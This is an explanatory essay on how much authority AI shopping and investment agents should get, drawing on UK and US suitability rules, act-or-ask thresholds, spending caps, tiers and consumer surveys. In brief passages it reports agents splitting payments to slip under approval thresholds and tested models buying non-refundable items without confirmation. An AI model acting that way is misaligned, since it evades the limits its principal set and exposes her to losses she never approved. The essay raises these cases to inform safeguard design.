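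A firm can rely on what the client has told it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. If it has a continuing relationship with her, it must also have procedures for keeping the information current. A firm whose agent has live access to her bank account probably has to meet a higher standard. If her salary stopped in March, a human adviser who sees her once a year might not know, but a firm whose agent reads the account every day would struggle to claim that it didn't.

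Retailers have no comparable duty. A shoe shop doesn't have to ask whether a runner can afford the shoes or already owns three pairs, so its checks won't catch a bad goal she sets her agent.

### Risk tolerance and ability to bear loss

Risk tolerance is how much loss an investor is willing to accept. Capacity for loss is how much she can afford to lose, given her circumstances, and the two can differ widely. Suppose she has £10,000, says she could live with a 30% fall, and needs £9,000 next year for a house deposit. She is willing to lose £3,000 but can afford to lose only £1,000. A suitable investment has to stay within the lower of the two limits.

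The opposite case is a retired client with a generous pension and £200,000 in savings who loses sleep over a 5% fall. She could afford a larger loss, but that doesn't make a risky fund suitable for her.

An agent can estimate a client's capacity for loss from account balances, bills and the date of a planned purchase. Risk tolerance is much harder to estimate because it has to come from the client, and people who say they would stay invested through a 30% fall sometimes sell halfway down. The FCA's *CP26/10* (2026) proposes simpler advice rules under which firms would assess a single "attitude to risk" and wouldn't need complex tools or detailed questionnaires. They would still have to consider the client's ability to bear losses, in proportion to the advice.

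### The American rules

In the United States, the rules depend on who gives the advice. Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer. The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest. The customer's profile includes age, other investments, finances, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker must also disclose conflicts of interest and, in some cases, reduce or remove them.

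A broker who makes reasonable efforts but can't get some of the information must consider whether they know enough to make any recommendation. The regulation generally doesn't require brokers to monitor the account afterwards unless they have agreed to.

Investment advisers have a *fiduciary duty* to serve the client's best interest and not put their own ahead of it. The SEC interprets this duty as requiring advisers to make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and to update it when circumstances change. An adviser that manages an account continuously must normally monitor it too. This duty is a closer model for an agent that trades for months under one mandate than the broker's rule, which applies mainly when a recommendation is made.

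### How long it takes to learn from results

The runner will know within minutes of opening the parcel whether the shoes fit. Some faults take longer to appear, such as a sole that wears out after two months, and she may never learn that another shop had the same pair for £10 less. But she usually gets a clear answer in time to return the shoes, and the agent can use that answer when it buys the next pair.

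An investor has to wait much longer to learn whether a strategy is any good. Suppose a strategy beats its benchmark, a comparable mix of ordinary index funds, by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its *information ratio* is the average divided by the standard deviation, or 0.3. On £6,000, the strategy earns an average of £90 a year more than the benchmark, but a typical year falls between £210 behind and £390 ahead. If the yearly differences follow a normal distribution, the strategy will lag the benchmark in about 38% of years, even though it is better on average.

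Luck averages out slowly. After T years, the uncertainty in the average is the yearly variability divided by √T. The t-statistic compares the average with that uncertainty, so for this strategy it is about

t = 0.3 × √T.

Researchers commonly want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. Reaching it takes (2 ÷ 0.3)², or about 44 years of results. Even after that long, an equally good strategy would have only about a 50% chance of passing the test. An 80% chance would require roughly 90 years.

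Checking returns more often doesn't help. Monthly figures give twelve times as many observations as annual ones, but each is proportionally noisier, which cancels the gain. Having more customers doesn't help much either, because 1,000 investors who follow the same strategy get nearly the same returns, which amount to one track record. By contrast, an agent that buys shoes for 1,000 runners gets 1,000 largely separate results within weeks.

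The formula also assumes that the strategy and the market stay the same, which is unlikely over 44 years, especially for an agent whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. A strategy with an information ratio of 1 would need only four years, but very few strategies sustain that ratio.

Some feedback about investing comes sooner. The day after a rebalancing trade, the investor can see whether the agent bought the right fund, what it paid and whether her portfolio matches her target mix, but she can't yet tell whether that target was wise.

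### How much information is enough?

Collecting more information makes advice more expensive. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA believes that firms often collect more than they need to make a suitable recommendation, largely to protect themselves if the regulator later challenges them. One result is that many people get no advice.

The FCA therefore proposed in March 2026 that advisers consider "sufficient" rather than "necessary" information. In December it published the final rules in *PS26/27* (2026), which let firms give "limited scope" advice on a particular need without reviewing the client's whole finances. The rules take effect on 2 June 2027, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*. The FCA estimates that over 200,000 people could gain access to this or to tiered ongoing advice, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope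 advice to launch in 2027* (2026).

Advisers will still need whatever information is relevant to the question they answer. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains how the ombudsman, which decides customers' complaints against financial firms, will judge such advice. A firm may be able to skip the knowledge test if it reasonably finds that the product's target market includes people with no experience of that type of product. Firms will also judge how often to review a client's circumstances, instead of doing so every year.

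Targeted support, a service available since April 2026, requires even less detail about the individual. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* describes how firms make recommendations to a defined group of consumers with a shared need, without tailoring them to each person.

The consumer group Which? warned during the consultation that firms might take "sufficient" as a signal to check less, which could leave clients who want comprehensive advice with unsuitable recommendations. It also worried about those clients' chances of redress. Reduced checking seems a bigger risk with agents, because a developer could build one narrow definition of "relevant" into a system that serves a million people.

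Cost is a weaker reason for an agent to ask for less information than it is for a human adviser. An adviser might spend an hour reading a client's pension statements, while an agent can read them in seconds for a few pence. If the agent still shouldn't see everything, the main reason is privacy.

### Fragmented accounts and private data

Most people's finances are spread across several providers, so an agent that can see only one account may do the wrong thing. Mills points out that providers describe their products differently and that there is no universal catalogue software can read.

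An agent needs to know about all of an investor's accounts before it rebalances any of them. Suppose an investor wants 60% of her money in shares and 40% in bonds. On one platform she has £36,000 in shares and £14,000 in bonds, so an agent that sees only this account sells £6,000 of shares to restore the mix. But she also holds £20,000 of bonds with another provider. Across both accounts, shares make up only 51%, and the sale cuts them to 43%. The agent should have moved £6,000 from bonds into shares.

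Open banking already lets people in the UK share data from their payment accounts with other firms. Open finance would extend this to areas such as pensions and investments. Mills sees open finance as a possible source of observation data for agents. He also considers an approach that regulators wouldn't have to impose, in which firms connect their systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI models to outside tools and data. But a bank could technically comply with the standard while sharing as little data as possible.

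An agent with access to a year of bank transactions can learn about its user's clinic visits, union membership, religious donations, gambling and friends' names. Very little of that would affect a decision about a £6,000 trade. UK data protection law generally requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, so a firm can't justify collecting everything on the grounds that some of it might be useful.

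Sellers can also use the information against the principal. If a retailer learns that the runner's agent may spend £65, it has less reason to offer the shoes at £58. Mills worries that firms with detailed data could tailor prices and presentation to exploit people's circumstances and vulnerabilities, although he thinks an independent agent might protect them by controlling what firms can see.

People seem reluctant to give agents this access. In the survey that Mills commissioned, 68% of UK adults were concerned about misuse of their data, and 21% of AI users trusted AI to handle personal information responsibly. 13% would give AI tools real-time access to their financial information. That figure almost certainly refers to all adults, because the one passage that applies it only to people who use AI for financial services then gives 36% for people who use AI for personal finance or financial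 products. Yet 24% of those who use AI for financial services had already uploaded personal data or documents. People may be more willing to share one file for one question than to give continuous access to an account.

An agent can answer some questions without seeing the full record. Before investing £6,000, it could ask the bank whether that much would be left after three months of regular bills, and get back only a yes or a no. Banks would have to build such a service, and it wouldn't solve the two-account problem above. For that, the agent needs to know her balances and holdings, but not her individual purchases.

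### Does better data justify more authority?

An agent with full data could arguably have more freedom over some investments than over shoes. Every unit of a given fund is identical, its price is public, and an investor can put her target mix, horizon and cost limit into numbers. But two runners with the same size feet can disagree about the same shoe. A runner may not know what she dislikes about a shoe until she puts it on, and an agent can't learn this from her bank records.

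Discretionary management is a precedent, since managers who have the required information can already trade without the client approving each trade. It can take decades of results to tell skill from luck, so suitability rules judge a decision mainly by whether it fitted what the manager knew, or should have known, at the time. A regulator could apply the same test to an agent.

But complete records only prevent mistakes that come from not knowing the client's finances. The agent can't use them to determine which fund will do better next year. They may also miss plans she hasn't acted on, such as leaving her job or separating from her partner. And detailed data could make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

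The case for more authority is therefore strongest for rebalancing to a mix that the investor has already chosen. If the agent can see all her accounts and her tax position, it can work out the right trade, and she can check it the next day. The case is much weaker for letting the agent choose the mix. If the agent buys her ten pairs of shoes and nine fit, she has useful evidence about its shopping. But ten years of returns from the strategy above would give an expected t-statistic of only 0.95, which is weak evidence of skill.

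Full data would be an even weaker reason to let an agent make the £60,000 pension transfer alone. UK law requires savers to take regulated advice before they give up guaranteed benefits worth more than £30,000, and under FCA guidance advisers should start by assuming that a transfer out of a salary-related scheme is unsuitable. An agent could help by collecting the scheme documents, spending records and health information for the adviser. But the value of a guaranteed income depends heavily on how long the saver lives, which the agent cannot learn from her accounts.

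## When is it justified to let an agent act without asking?

Even an agent with good data will sometimes do things its principal would have stopped. She can prevent many of these mistakes by making it ask first, but each question takes some of her time, and a good offer may disappear before she answers. The agent should ask when the mistakes she would catch would do more harm than the interruptions and missed offers.

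### Act, ask or do nothing

Software designers faced this problem long before agents could spend money. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the emails its user opened and offered to put meetings in the calendar. Trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, it estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking, depending on which option had the highest expected value for the user.

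Suppose a program can either draft a calendar appointment or first ask whether the user wants one. Drafting it immediately is better when the user wants it, but asking is less annoying when they don't. Horvitz showed that this produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the appointment. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more irritating to someone absorbed in another task, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

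The same reasoning gives a rule for money. Let p be the chance that the principal would object to the action, q the chance that asking catches the error, U the unrecoverable loss, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly her time. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × U. If it asks, she always pays c, and she still suffers the loss when she approves something she should have rejected. Acting is cheaper when

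p × U < c + p × (1 − q) × U,

which simplifies to

p × q × U < c.

The left side is the expected saving from asking. The benefit of a good purchase does not appear because she gets it whether or not the agent asks, provided the offer is still there when she answers. If the offer might be gone by then, c should include the expected cost of the delay. Horvitz's version has no q, and it scores outcomes from 0 to 1 instead of in pounds.

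Doing nothing becomes the best choice when the principal probably doesn't want the purchase. Suppose a pair of shoes would be worth £10 more to the runner than its price, and a mistake would cost her £5 in return postage. If q is 0.8 and c is £0.50, the agent should buy the shoes when the chance that she would object is below 12.5%, ask when it is between 12.5% and about 86%, and drop the idea when it is higher. In a lecture on Horvitz's analysis, Mutlu calls the three options "act", "ask" and "wait". Waiting can be useful for shopping agents, because one evening message with four questions probably takes less of her attention than four messages during the day.

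### The four cases

The table below uses invented values of p = 0.05, q = 0.8 and c = £0.50. The cost of asking, c, is about two minutes of the principal's time at £15 an hour.

| Action | Unrecoverable loss | Expected saving from asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 returnable shoes | £5 | £0.20 | Act |
| £600 non-refundable hotel stay | £600 | £24 | Ask |
| £6,000 rebalancing trade, noticed the same day | £12 | £0.48 | Act, but only just |
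| The same trade, noticed after a 10% adverse move | £600 | £24 | Ask |
| £60,000 pension transfer | £12,000 | £480 | Ask |

With these values, the agent should ask whenever the unrecoverable loss is above £12.50, which is £0.50 divided by 0.04. This calculation doesn't use the purchase price. The shoes stay below the £12.50 threshold even if there is a 10% chance that the runner misses the return deadline, which raises her expected unrecoverable loss to £10.50 and the saving from asking to £0.42.

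For the rebalancing trade, the expected costs of asking and not asking are so close that a small change in any estimate would reverse the result. At p = 0.06, asking saves £0.58. The £24 figure is for a bad case, not an average one, because the market could equally move in the investor's favour. An investor who cares only about average results could therefore let the agent trade alone, while one who would hate to lose £600 could make it ask first or message her after each trade.

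For the hotel, asking is worth more than an hour and a half of the guest's time if the prompt includes the details that matter. A guest asked only "Book this hotel for £600?" might catch just one mistake in ten, which would cut the saving from £24 to £3. Adding "no refund if your dates change" could bring q back to 0.8, which on these numbers would save another £21 per booking.

A 5% chance of objection is far too low for the pension. Advisers are supposed to start by assuming that such a transfer is unsuitable, so p = 0.5 would be more reasonable. A saver who doesn't know what her guarantee is worth is also unlikely to spot the problem. If she would catch it one time in ten, asking her saves £600 on average, while asking an adviser with q = 0.8 saves £4,800. On those assumptions, it would be worth paying the adviser up to £4,200, even if the law didn't require advice.

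The agent can sometimes reduce U instead of asking first. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. If the agent isn't sure of the guest's dates, it could reserve a room tonight with free cancellation and ask her tomorrow about the cheaper rate.

Pounds measure harm imperfectly, so the rule needs some adjustment. The agent should use a larger U for someone who can't easily absorb the loss. A runner who boycotts a brand would object to a pair of its shoes even if returning them were free, and it is easier to exclude the brand in the mandate than to put a price on her objection.

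### Why a cap can be the best limit

A principal who won't always be available to answer questions may have to decide in advance which choices the agent can make. Economists call this the delegation problem. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) trace it to Bengt Holmström, who studied in 1977 how much freedom to give an agent that knows more than its principal but has slightly different aims. With more freedom, the principal benefits more from the agent's knowledge but also loses more from its differing aims.

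Suppose the right amount to spend on a purchase is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and only the agent finds out what it is. The agent always aims to spend £10 too much, perhaps because retailers pay its developer a commission. The principal's loss grows with the square of the error, so being £20 out is four times as bad as being £10 out.

If we rescale the amounts to run from 0 to 1, the agent's bias is b = 0.1. When b is below one half, the best cap is 1 − b, which here is £90. The derivation takes five steps:

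1. Call the cap k. The agent spends the right amount plus b if the cap allows it, and otherwise spends k. The cap therefore binds whenever the right amount is above k − b.
2. Moving the cap slightly changes what the agent spends only in those cases.
3. In all of them it spends the same amount, k. With quadratic losses, the best single amount for a group of cases is the average of their right amounts.
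4. The right amounts in those cases are spread evenly between k − b and 1, so their average is (k − b + 1) ÷ 2.
5. Setting k equal to that average gives 2k = k − b + 1, so k = 1 − b.

The £90 cap limits the agent when the right amount is above £80. Right amounts between £80 and £100 average £90, so the principal couldn't do better in those cases without knowing more.

Her average loss is b² − (4/3)b³ with the best cap, b² with no cap, and 1/12 if she ignores the agent and always spends £50. The table gives these losses in squared pounds.

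| Agent's overspending | Best cap | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with no cap | Average loss if she always spends £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £90 | 87 | 100 | 833 |
| £25 | £75 | 417 | 625 | 833 |
| £40 | £60 | 747 | 1,600 | 833 |
| £50 | £50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 |

If the agent overspends by only £10, the user gains a lot by delegating and only a little more by adding a spending cap. At £40, delegating is much worse than not delegating if there is no cap, but slightly better if there is one. At £50, the best cap is the amount she would have chosen anyway, so she gains nothing from delegating.

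A more complicated limit would do worse. Suppose she also bans spending between £40 and £50. When the agent wants to spend £43, it now spends £40, which is £7 too much instead of £10. But when it wants to spend £47, it spends £50, which is £13 too much instead of £10. The average error is still £10, but the squared errors add up to 218 instead of 200.

Economists have found that simple limits work well under other assumptions too. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, showed that a single continuous range of permitted choices is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, showed that a principal who doesn't know how biased an agent is should still give every agent the same cap if large errors matter enough to her.

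If a user is also unsure which way her agent is biased, she may need to set a minimum as well as a maximum. Laussel and Long (2019) found that when voters don't know a politician's preferred policy, the best constitution sets both limits. A runner who doesn't know whether her agent favours luxury shops or discount ones might tell it to spend between £40 and £65.

### Where the theory fits an AI agent badly

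In Holmström's model, the agent already knows the right amount, but an AI agent often has to guess. Ball and Gao examined an agent that starts with no better information than the principal and has to make an effort to get it. The principal may then do best to ban the option the agent would pick without research, which gives the agent a reason to investigate. Such a ban can motivate a human adviser who dislikes effort but wants a say in the decision. It is a poor fit for an AI agent, because the developer can require the agent to read the return terms before it buys.

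AI agents also make different errors from Holmström's agent, which is wrong by the same amount every time. An AI agent might choose well 99 times and then spend £600 instead of £60 because it misread a decimal point. A £65 cap would stop that purchase, but the formula 1 − b doesn't explain why.

The model also varies only the amount, so a £600 refundable room and a £600 non-refundable room are identical in it. A price cap would allow both or block both. The principal therefore has to limit the kind of purchase as well as its size.

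Finally, the principal in the model can't answer questions, so if the right pair costs £95 and the cap is £90, the agent has to settle for something cheaper. In practice, an agent that acts within limits can ask her about the £95 pair, so the only downside of a low cap may be the two minutes she spends answering. This is a reason to set the cap lower than the theory suggests.

The theory is still useful for spotting bias. An agent that overspends by £10 under the best cap will spend exactly £90 on 20% of its purchases. If many of an agent's purchases are at or just below the limit, the principal should check whether it is spending more than she needs.

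### The case for tiers

Hardly anyone will estimate p, q, U and c before buying shoes, so tiers can serve as a rough substitute. The principal or the developer sorts actions by how much they could cost and how easily they can be undone, then sets one autonomy level for each group. The runner might let her agent buy returnable goods for up to £65, require approval for anything non-refundable, and limit it to helping her with pension decisions.

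Mills supports this approach. He expects retail finance to use a "risk-tiered model" that also considers reversibility, with a person still approving, reviewing or taking over cases such as complex complaints and disputed transactions. He also recommends that the FCA's AI systems prepare actions for supervisors to approve, rather than act alone while supervisors watch. But he doesn't say how large a loss should move an action into a stricter tier, so his review supports the general principle better than it supports any particular threshold.

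One argument for tiers is that they are proportionate, since buying shoes needs less care than managing a pension. Mills makes a similar point about data, noting that a mortgage application needs verified and auditable income figures, while lower-risk decisions can rely on less precise data.

Tiers also save the principal's attention. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a month, of which 95 could lose £5 each and five could lose £600 each. With the same values as before, asking about all 100 saves £139 in expected losses and costs £50 in time, for a net gain of £89. Asking about only the five large ones saves £120 and costs £2.50, for a net gain of £117.50. It also takes the principal over three hours less each month than asking about all 100.

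A firm may not count the customer's time this way, because the time isn't its own. Mills predicts that a firm will require its own human confirmation at every step if it can't tell who will pay for a third-party agent's mistake. That could be sensible for the firm and still be bad for the customer, who answers 95 questions worth £0.20 each.

The argument for letting agents act is strongest when people currently do nothing. According to Mills, £300 billion of UK savings sits in low-interest accounts. An extra percentage point of interest would be worth £3 billion a year. A saver with £6,000 earning 1% would earn an extra £180 a year by moving it to an account that pays 4%. If her agent asks for permission and she takes three months to answer, the delay costs her £45. Choosing the wrong easy-access account would probably cost her a few pounds, so the agent should usually move the money without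 asking. If the new account locked her savings away for a year, the agent would first need to know whether she might want them during that time.

Not all of that £3 billion would reach savers. Banks can afford to pay some customers well partly because others never switch. If agents moved everyone's money to the best account, the best rates would probably fall. Mills also expects that constant switching could change how firms price savings. Even so, people who never have time to compare accounts would probably gain the most.

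### Nobody knows the error rate

The most obvious objection to the act-or-ask rule is that p = 0.05 is made up. A new agent has no track record, and an old one may become more or less reliable when its developer changes the model. The rate also varies from task to task, so a good record of buying shoes is weak evidence that an agent will book hotels reliably.

But the principal can often make the right decision without knowing p precisely. She can calculate the value of p at which her decision would change, c ÷ (q × U), and consider whether the true p could plausibly be on the other side of it from her rough estimate.

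| Action | Chance of objection above which the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| £60 shoes | 12.5%, or 1 in 8 |
| £600 hotel stay | About 0.1%, or 1 in 960 |
| £6,000 trade, noticed the same day | About 5.2%, or 1 in 19 |
| £60,000 pension transfer | About 0.005%, or 1 in 19,200 |

An agent should ask before booking a hotel, because nobody has good grounds to believe that its choice would upset its principal less than once in 960 bookings. The principal can let it buy shoes without asking unless she thinks it would get more than one pair in eight wrong. Over time, the agent's past performance can narrow the range of plausible error rates.

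The benefit of asking about the shoes is too close to its cost to say whether the agent should ask, but for the same reason a wrong choice would matter little. If p for the shoes were really 15%, asking would save £0.60 and cost £0.50, so not asking would cost her only 10p per pair on average. This reasoning no longer holds if someone is causing the errors deliberately. A fraudster who learns which payments an agent makes without asking will target those, and an error rate measured under normal conditions would then be far too low.

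### Small errors with one cause, and split payments

The rule can also fail when an agent applies it to each payment separately. If 1,000 payments could each lose £5, and asking about any one saves only £0.20, the agent never asks. But if they all depend on the same account number, one question about that number would save £200.

The solution is to add up the possible loss from each cause instead of judging each payment separately. The agent asks before it first pays someone new, starts a subscription or relies on a new source of prices, and then makes the later payments without asking. A cap on total spending limits the loss from any shared cause nobody anticipated.

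Limits for each customer won't protect against a fault that affects many customers at once. If an agent loses £5 for each of a million users, each loss is well below the user's limit, but the total is £5 million. Mills warns that firms relying on the same models may behave in similar ways, and that consumers may be harmed by thousands of tiny decisions before they notice. The developer therefore has a reason to test for errors that no individual user would find worth checking, and regulators need to look for patterns across firms.

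Payments can also fall below a threshold because someone has split them up. An agent allowed to lose up to £12.50 on each payment without asking could buy £600 of non-refundable travel credit in 50 payments of £12. It could learn to do this without intending to evade the limit, if its developer rewards it for finishing tasks without interrupting people. People do it deliberately with cash deposits, because US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

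A spending limit should treat linked payments as one, adding up everything the agent pays the same seller or spends for the same purpose. An agent with a £150 limit per calendar month could spend £150 on 31 May and another £150 on 1 June, but a limit on any 30-day period would prevent this. Software outside the model has to keep the running total, because the agent might lose track of it. A cumulative limit works only if it covers every agent and card, since spending could otherwise be split between them.

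### Approval by habit

An approval prompt is useful only if the person reads it. Someone who has said yes to 95 good purchases is likely to say yes to the next one without looking. Mills notes that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the system too readily.

In the example with 100 actions a month, suppose that asking about everything makes the principal careless, so q falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected saving drops from £139 to £69.50, and the net gain is £19.50 after subtracting £50 for her time. If asking about only the five large purchases keeps her alert, the net gain is £117.50. Approval fatigue is therefore a stronger argument against asking about everything than against tiers.

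Inattentive approval weakens the protection that the top tiers provide. Asking about the hotel is worthwhile if the guest would catch at least one mistake in 60, so the agent should ask even if she barely reads the prompt. But if she catches only one in ten, asking cuts her expected loss only from £30 to £27, so nobody should rely on her approval to prevent mistakes.

When the possible loss is as large as in the pension transfer, a developer shouldn't rely on a confirmation button. The agent can just explain the documents and leave the saver to deal with the adviser and the schemes herself. This slows the decision, but it is much harder to arrange a transfer out of habit than to tap "yes".

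A firm could also measure how carefully its reviewers check. Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray feed. A bank could similarly give its staff an occasional proposed payment with a deliberate mistake, and cancel the payment if they approve it. The share of these mistakes they catch is a direct estimate of q. This would be harder to do with customers, who might reasonably object to fake payment requests from their bank.

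### Adults who want fewer questions

Some people will find these limits patronising. An experienced investor who wants her agent to make £6,000 trades without asking is risking her own money, and a developer that refuses to allow this is substituting its judgement for hers.

The rule doesn't require this, because all its values can come from her. It uses the chance that *she* would object, and the cost of asking depends on how much she dislikes interruptions. If she values her time at £60 an hour and each question takes two minutes, asking costs her £2, and the threshold for asking rises from an unrecoverable loss of £12.50 to one of £50. In 1999, Horvitz's LookOut already let users say how much they valued each outcome, or set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves. Tiers can likewise be defaults that people change.

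A developer can't easily tell whether a user who wants higher limits is making an informed choice or a careless one. In a survey for Mills, 31% of UK adults were confident about using AI and aware of its limitations, while another 19% were confident but less aware of them. Both groups might ask for higher limits and sound equally sure. The developer could ask the user to confirm one concrete consequence, such as "your agent could lose £600 before you notice", which is a better test than asking whether she understands the risks.

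It can also make limits easier to lower than to raise. British gambling sites let customers reduce a deposit limit immediately, but must make them wait at least 24 hours to increase it. The same rule would mean a one-time delay of a day for an investor who wants a higher limit, and would give someone acting on impulse time to reconsider.

The case for overriding people's wishes is stronger when the loss is permanent and they can't easily judge what they are giving up. Even then, the rule needn't be a ban. The law requires a saver to take advice before a large pension transfer, but she can go ahead against that advice if she finds a scheme that will accept the money. An agent's developer could likewise require her to hear the objection, then leave the final decision to her.

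## How far do people let an agent go, and do shopping agents stop there?

Developers can start setting sensible defaults by asking people what they would let an agent do. The answers depend heavily on whether the agent would run errands, choose a product or pay for it.

### What people tell surveys

One of the larger surveys comes from Accenture, a consultancy that advises retailers and consumer brands. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 25,590 people in 16 countries, surveyed online in January. Of these, 74% would instruct an agent to do specific tasks, such as reordering a product, renewing a subscription or resolving a complaint. 32% would let it choose what to buy within a budget, but check its choice before approving the payment. Only 9% would let it choose and pay by itself within limits they had set. On the four-level scale, the second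 of these options is roughly *act with approval* and the third is *act within limits*.

Accenture's web summary says the 74% applies only if the agent acts strictly on instruction, so the figure can include someone who would let an agent return shoes but never buy them. In a separate question, 74% also said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. That seems inconsistent with the 9%, unless most people also wouldn't let their best friend shop for them unsupervised.

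People were most willing to let an agent buy recurring services such as insurance, phone contracts and utilities autonomously, with 12.5% allowing it. For the other four types of purchase, the share ranged from 7.0% to 8.6%. One interviewee in Hong Kong would let an agent buy detergent and rice but not choose a hotel room, because details like the view matter too much. Nearly a third of respondents said that trying an agent on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomy. Accenture infers that readiness could grow fast. That may be true, but Accenture also sells advice to the companies that would have to prepare.

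Gartner (2026), another research and advisory firm, gives marketers more or less the opposite advice. It recommends they spend on tools that help people compare products and find deals, rather than on fully autonomous shopping agents. In its survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy, which uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

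The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the survey behind the Mills review, asked about money more directly. Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. Each person saw one of five financial services in three versions. In the first, the AI made recommendations; in the second, it asked permission before each action; and in the third, it acted alone on rules or goals the person had set. The table shows how many said they would "definitely" or "probably" use each version.

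| Service | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All five together | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The FCA equates the final 20% to 11 million adults. But only 4%, or about 2 million people by the same calculation, would "definitely" use the autonomous version, while 41% definitely would not. About 1,000 people saw each service, so differences of less than about four points between services could easily be due to chance.

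Most people probably don't see much need for the least popular service, which moves money between their own accounts. Few wanted even the version that only makes recommendations, and interest then fell by a third, compared with almost half for insurance. The service's low popularity is therefore weak evidence that people don't think much about reversibility, even though it is the easiest to undo because the money can usually go straight back.

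People were also more pessimistic about mistakes when the agent was autonomous. For the version that only recommends, people who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by 20 percentage points, but for the autonomous version, those who expected more were ahead by 13 points.

### Why people use AI where mistakes cost most

Mills links the finding that one in five adults are open to autonomous AI with the finding that demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. But these come from different survey questions, and the second finding is about how people already use AI, mostly to help them understand their options. People's willingness to let AI act alone was no higher than average for saving and investing.

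According to Corporate Adviser's *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice*, 45% of people who had sought debt advice in the past year used AI for it. The figures were 34% for investing in shares and 29% for pensions. Only 5% of the sample had looked for pension advice, so the pension figure represents roughly 70 people.

People understandably want the most help with decisions where a mistake is most expensive. Someone considering a £60,000 pension transfer probably needs an adviser, unlike almost anyone buying £60 shoes, but only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. An AI model will answer follow-up questions at midnight for almost nothing. It may also be less embarrassing to talk to. In one survey question, 31% of AI users agreed that more AI in everyday finance would mean not having to discuss money troubles with another person.

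People can want help with a decision without wanting to hand it over. Of the people who used AI when shopping for financial products, 72% had it summarise or explain information, and 9% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. Among those who used it for investments, 78% compared its advice with other sources and 18% followed its suggestion.

Some people are much less careful and more willing to give up control. In the survey, 51% of regular AI users who trusted AI to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them would use the autonomous services, compared with 21% of regular users who didn't. Financially vulnerable people were also more interested than average, at 28%. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% wrongly thought they would have a formal route to complain if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. A developer who gives high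 limits to anyone who asks may therefore give them to many people who could least afford a loss.

### A test of when an agent should buy

The runner has to decide how far an agent may go in buying a particular pair of shoes, but survey questions are about agents in general. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how far people would let an agent go in specific cases, and whether AI models stopped at the same point. They work at ZOZO Research, the research arm of a Japanese online fashion retailer.

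The researchers started from real reviews on Amazon and Booking.com. For clothing, they looked for shoppers who had raised the same concern, such as a narrow fit, about at least two purchases. They then wrote a case in which everything favoured buying. The product suited the shopper's taste, the evidence settled her concern, she could return it, the price was normal and there was plenty of stock. They then changed one thing at a time, keeping the product and request the same. If a model bought in the original case but not in the altered one, the change was almost certainly the reason. A few further cases combined two or more warning signs.

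Fifteen people judged 270 of these cases, two thirds about fashion and the rest about hotels. They imagined being the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One person judged every case and the others judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 labels.

Even when everything favoured the purchase, participants withheld automatic buying in 37 of 63 labels, choosing not to buy in 4 and to require confirmation in 33. This counts against the act-or-ask rule, under which an agent should usually buy a cheap returnable item without asking. Participants may have wanted confirmation partly because the study never actually interrupted them. Some people may also enjoy choosing their own clothes, and the rule would have to include that as a benefit of being asked.

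The other 26 labels, or 41%, allowed automatic purchase. That is far more than the 9% in Accenture's survey, although the two samples are very different. People may give an agent more autonomy when they can see a specific product, price and return policy than when they answer a survey question about autonomy in general.

### Where the models went too far

Shimizu and colleagues gave the same cases to sixteen models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some smaller and older models. They did not test any of Anthropic's Claude models. They varied the shopper's standing instruction over five levels, from asking if there was any doubt to buying the best match without bothering to check.

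Price made little difference until it exceeded the maximum the shopper had set in each case. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models went ahead with 91% to 99% of otherwise good purchases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of that maximum. At 120%, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. For a runner with a £65 limit, an agent acting this way would treat a £7.80 pair and a £58.50 pair much the same, but refuse one at £78. The cap works, but a runner who sets it at £200 "just in case" shouldn't expect the agent to become more hesitant as the price approaches £200.

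The models' caution about other risks depended much more on the instruction. The table shows how often they declined to buy.

| Problem with the purchase | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes, with missing or conflicting evidence on the shopper's concern | 100% | 60% |
| Hotel, with missing or conflicting evidence on the guest's concern | 98% | 59% |
| Clothes, final sale | 92% | 17% |
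| Hotel, non-refundable | 81% | 10% |

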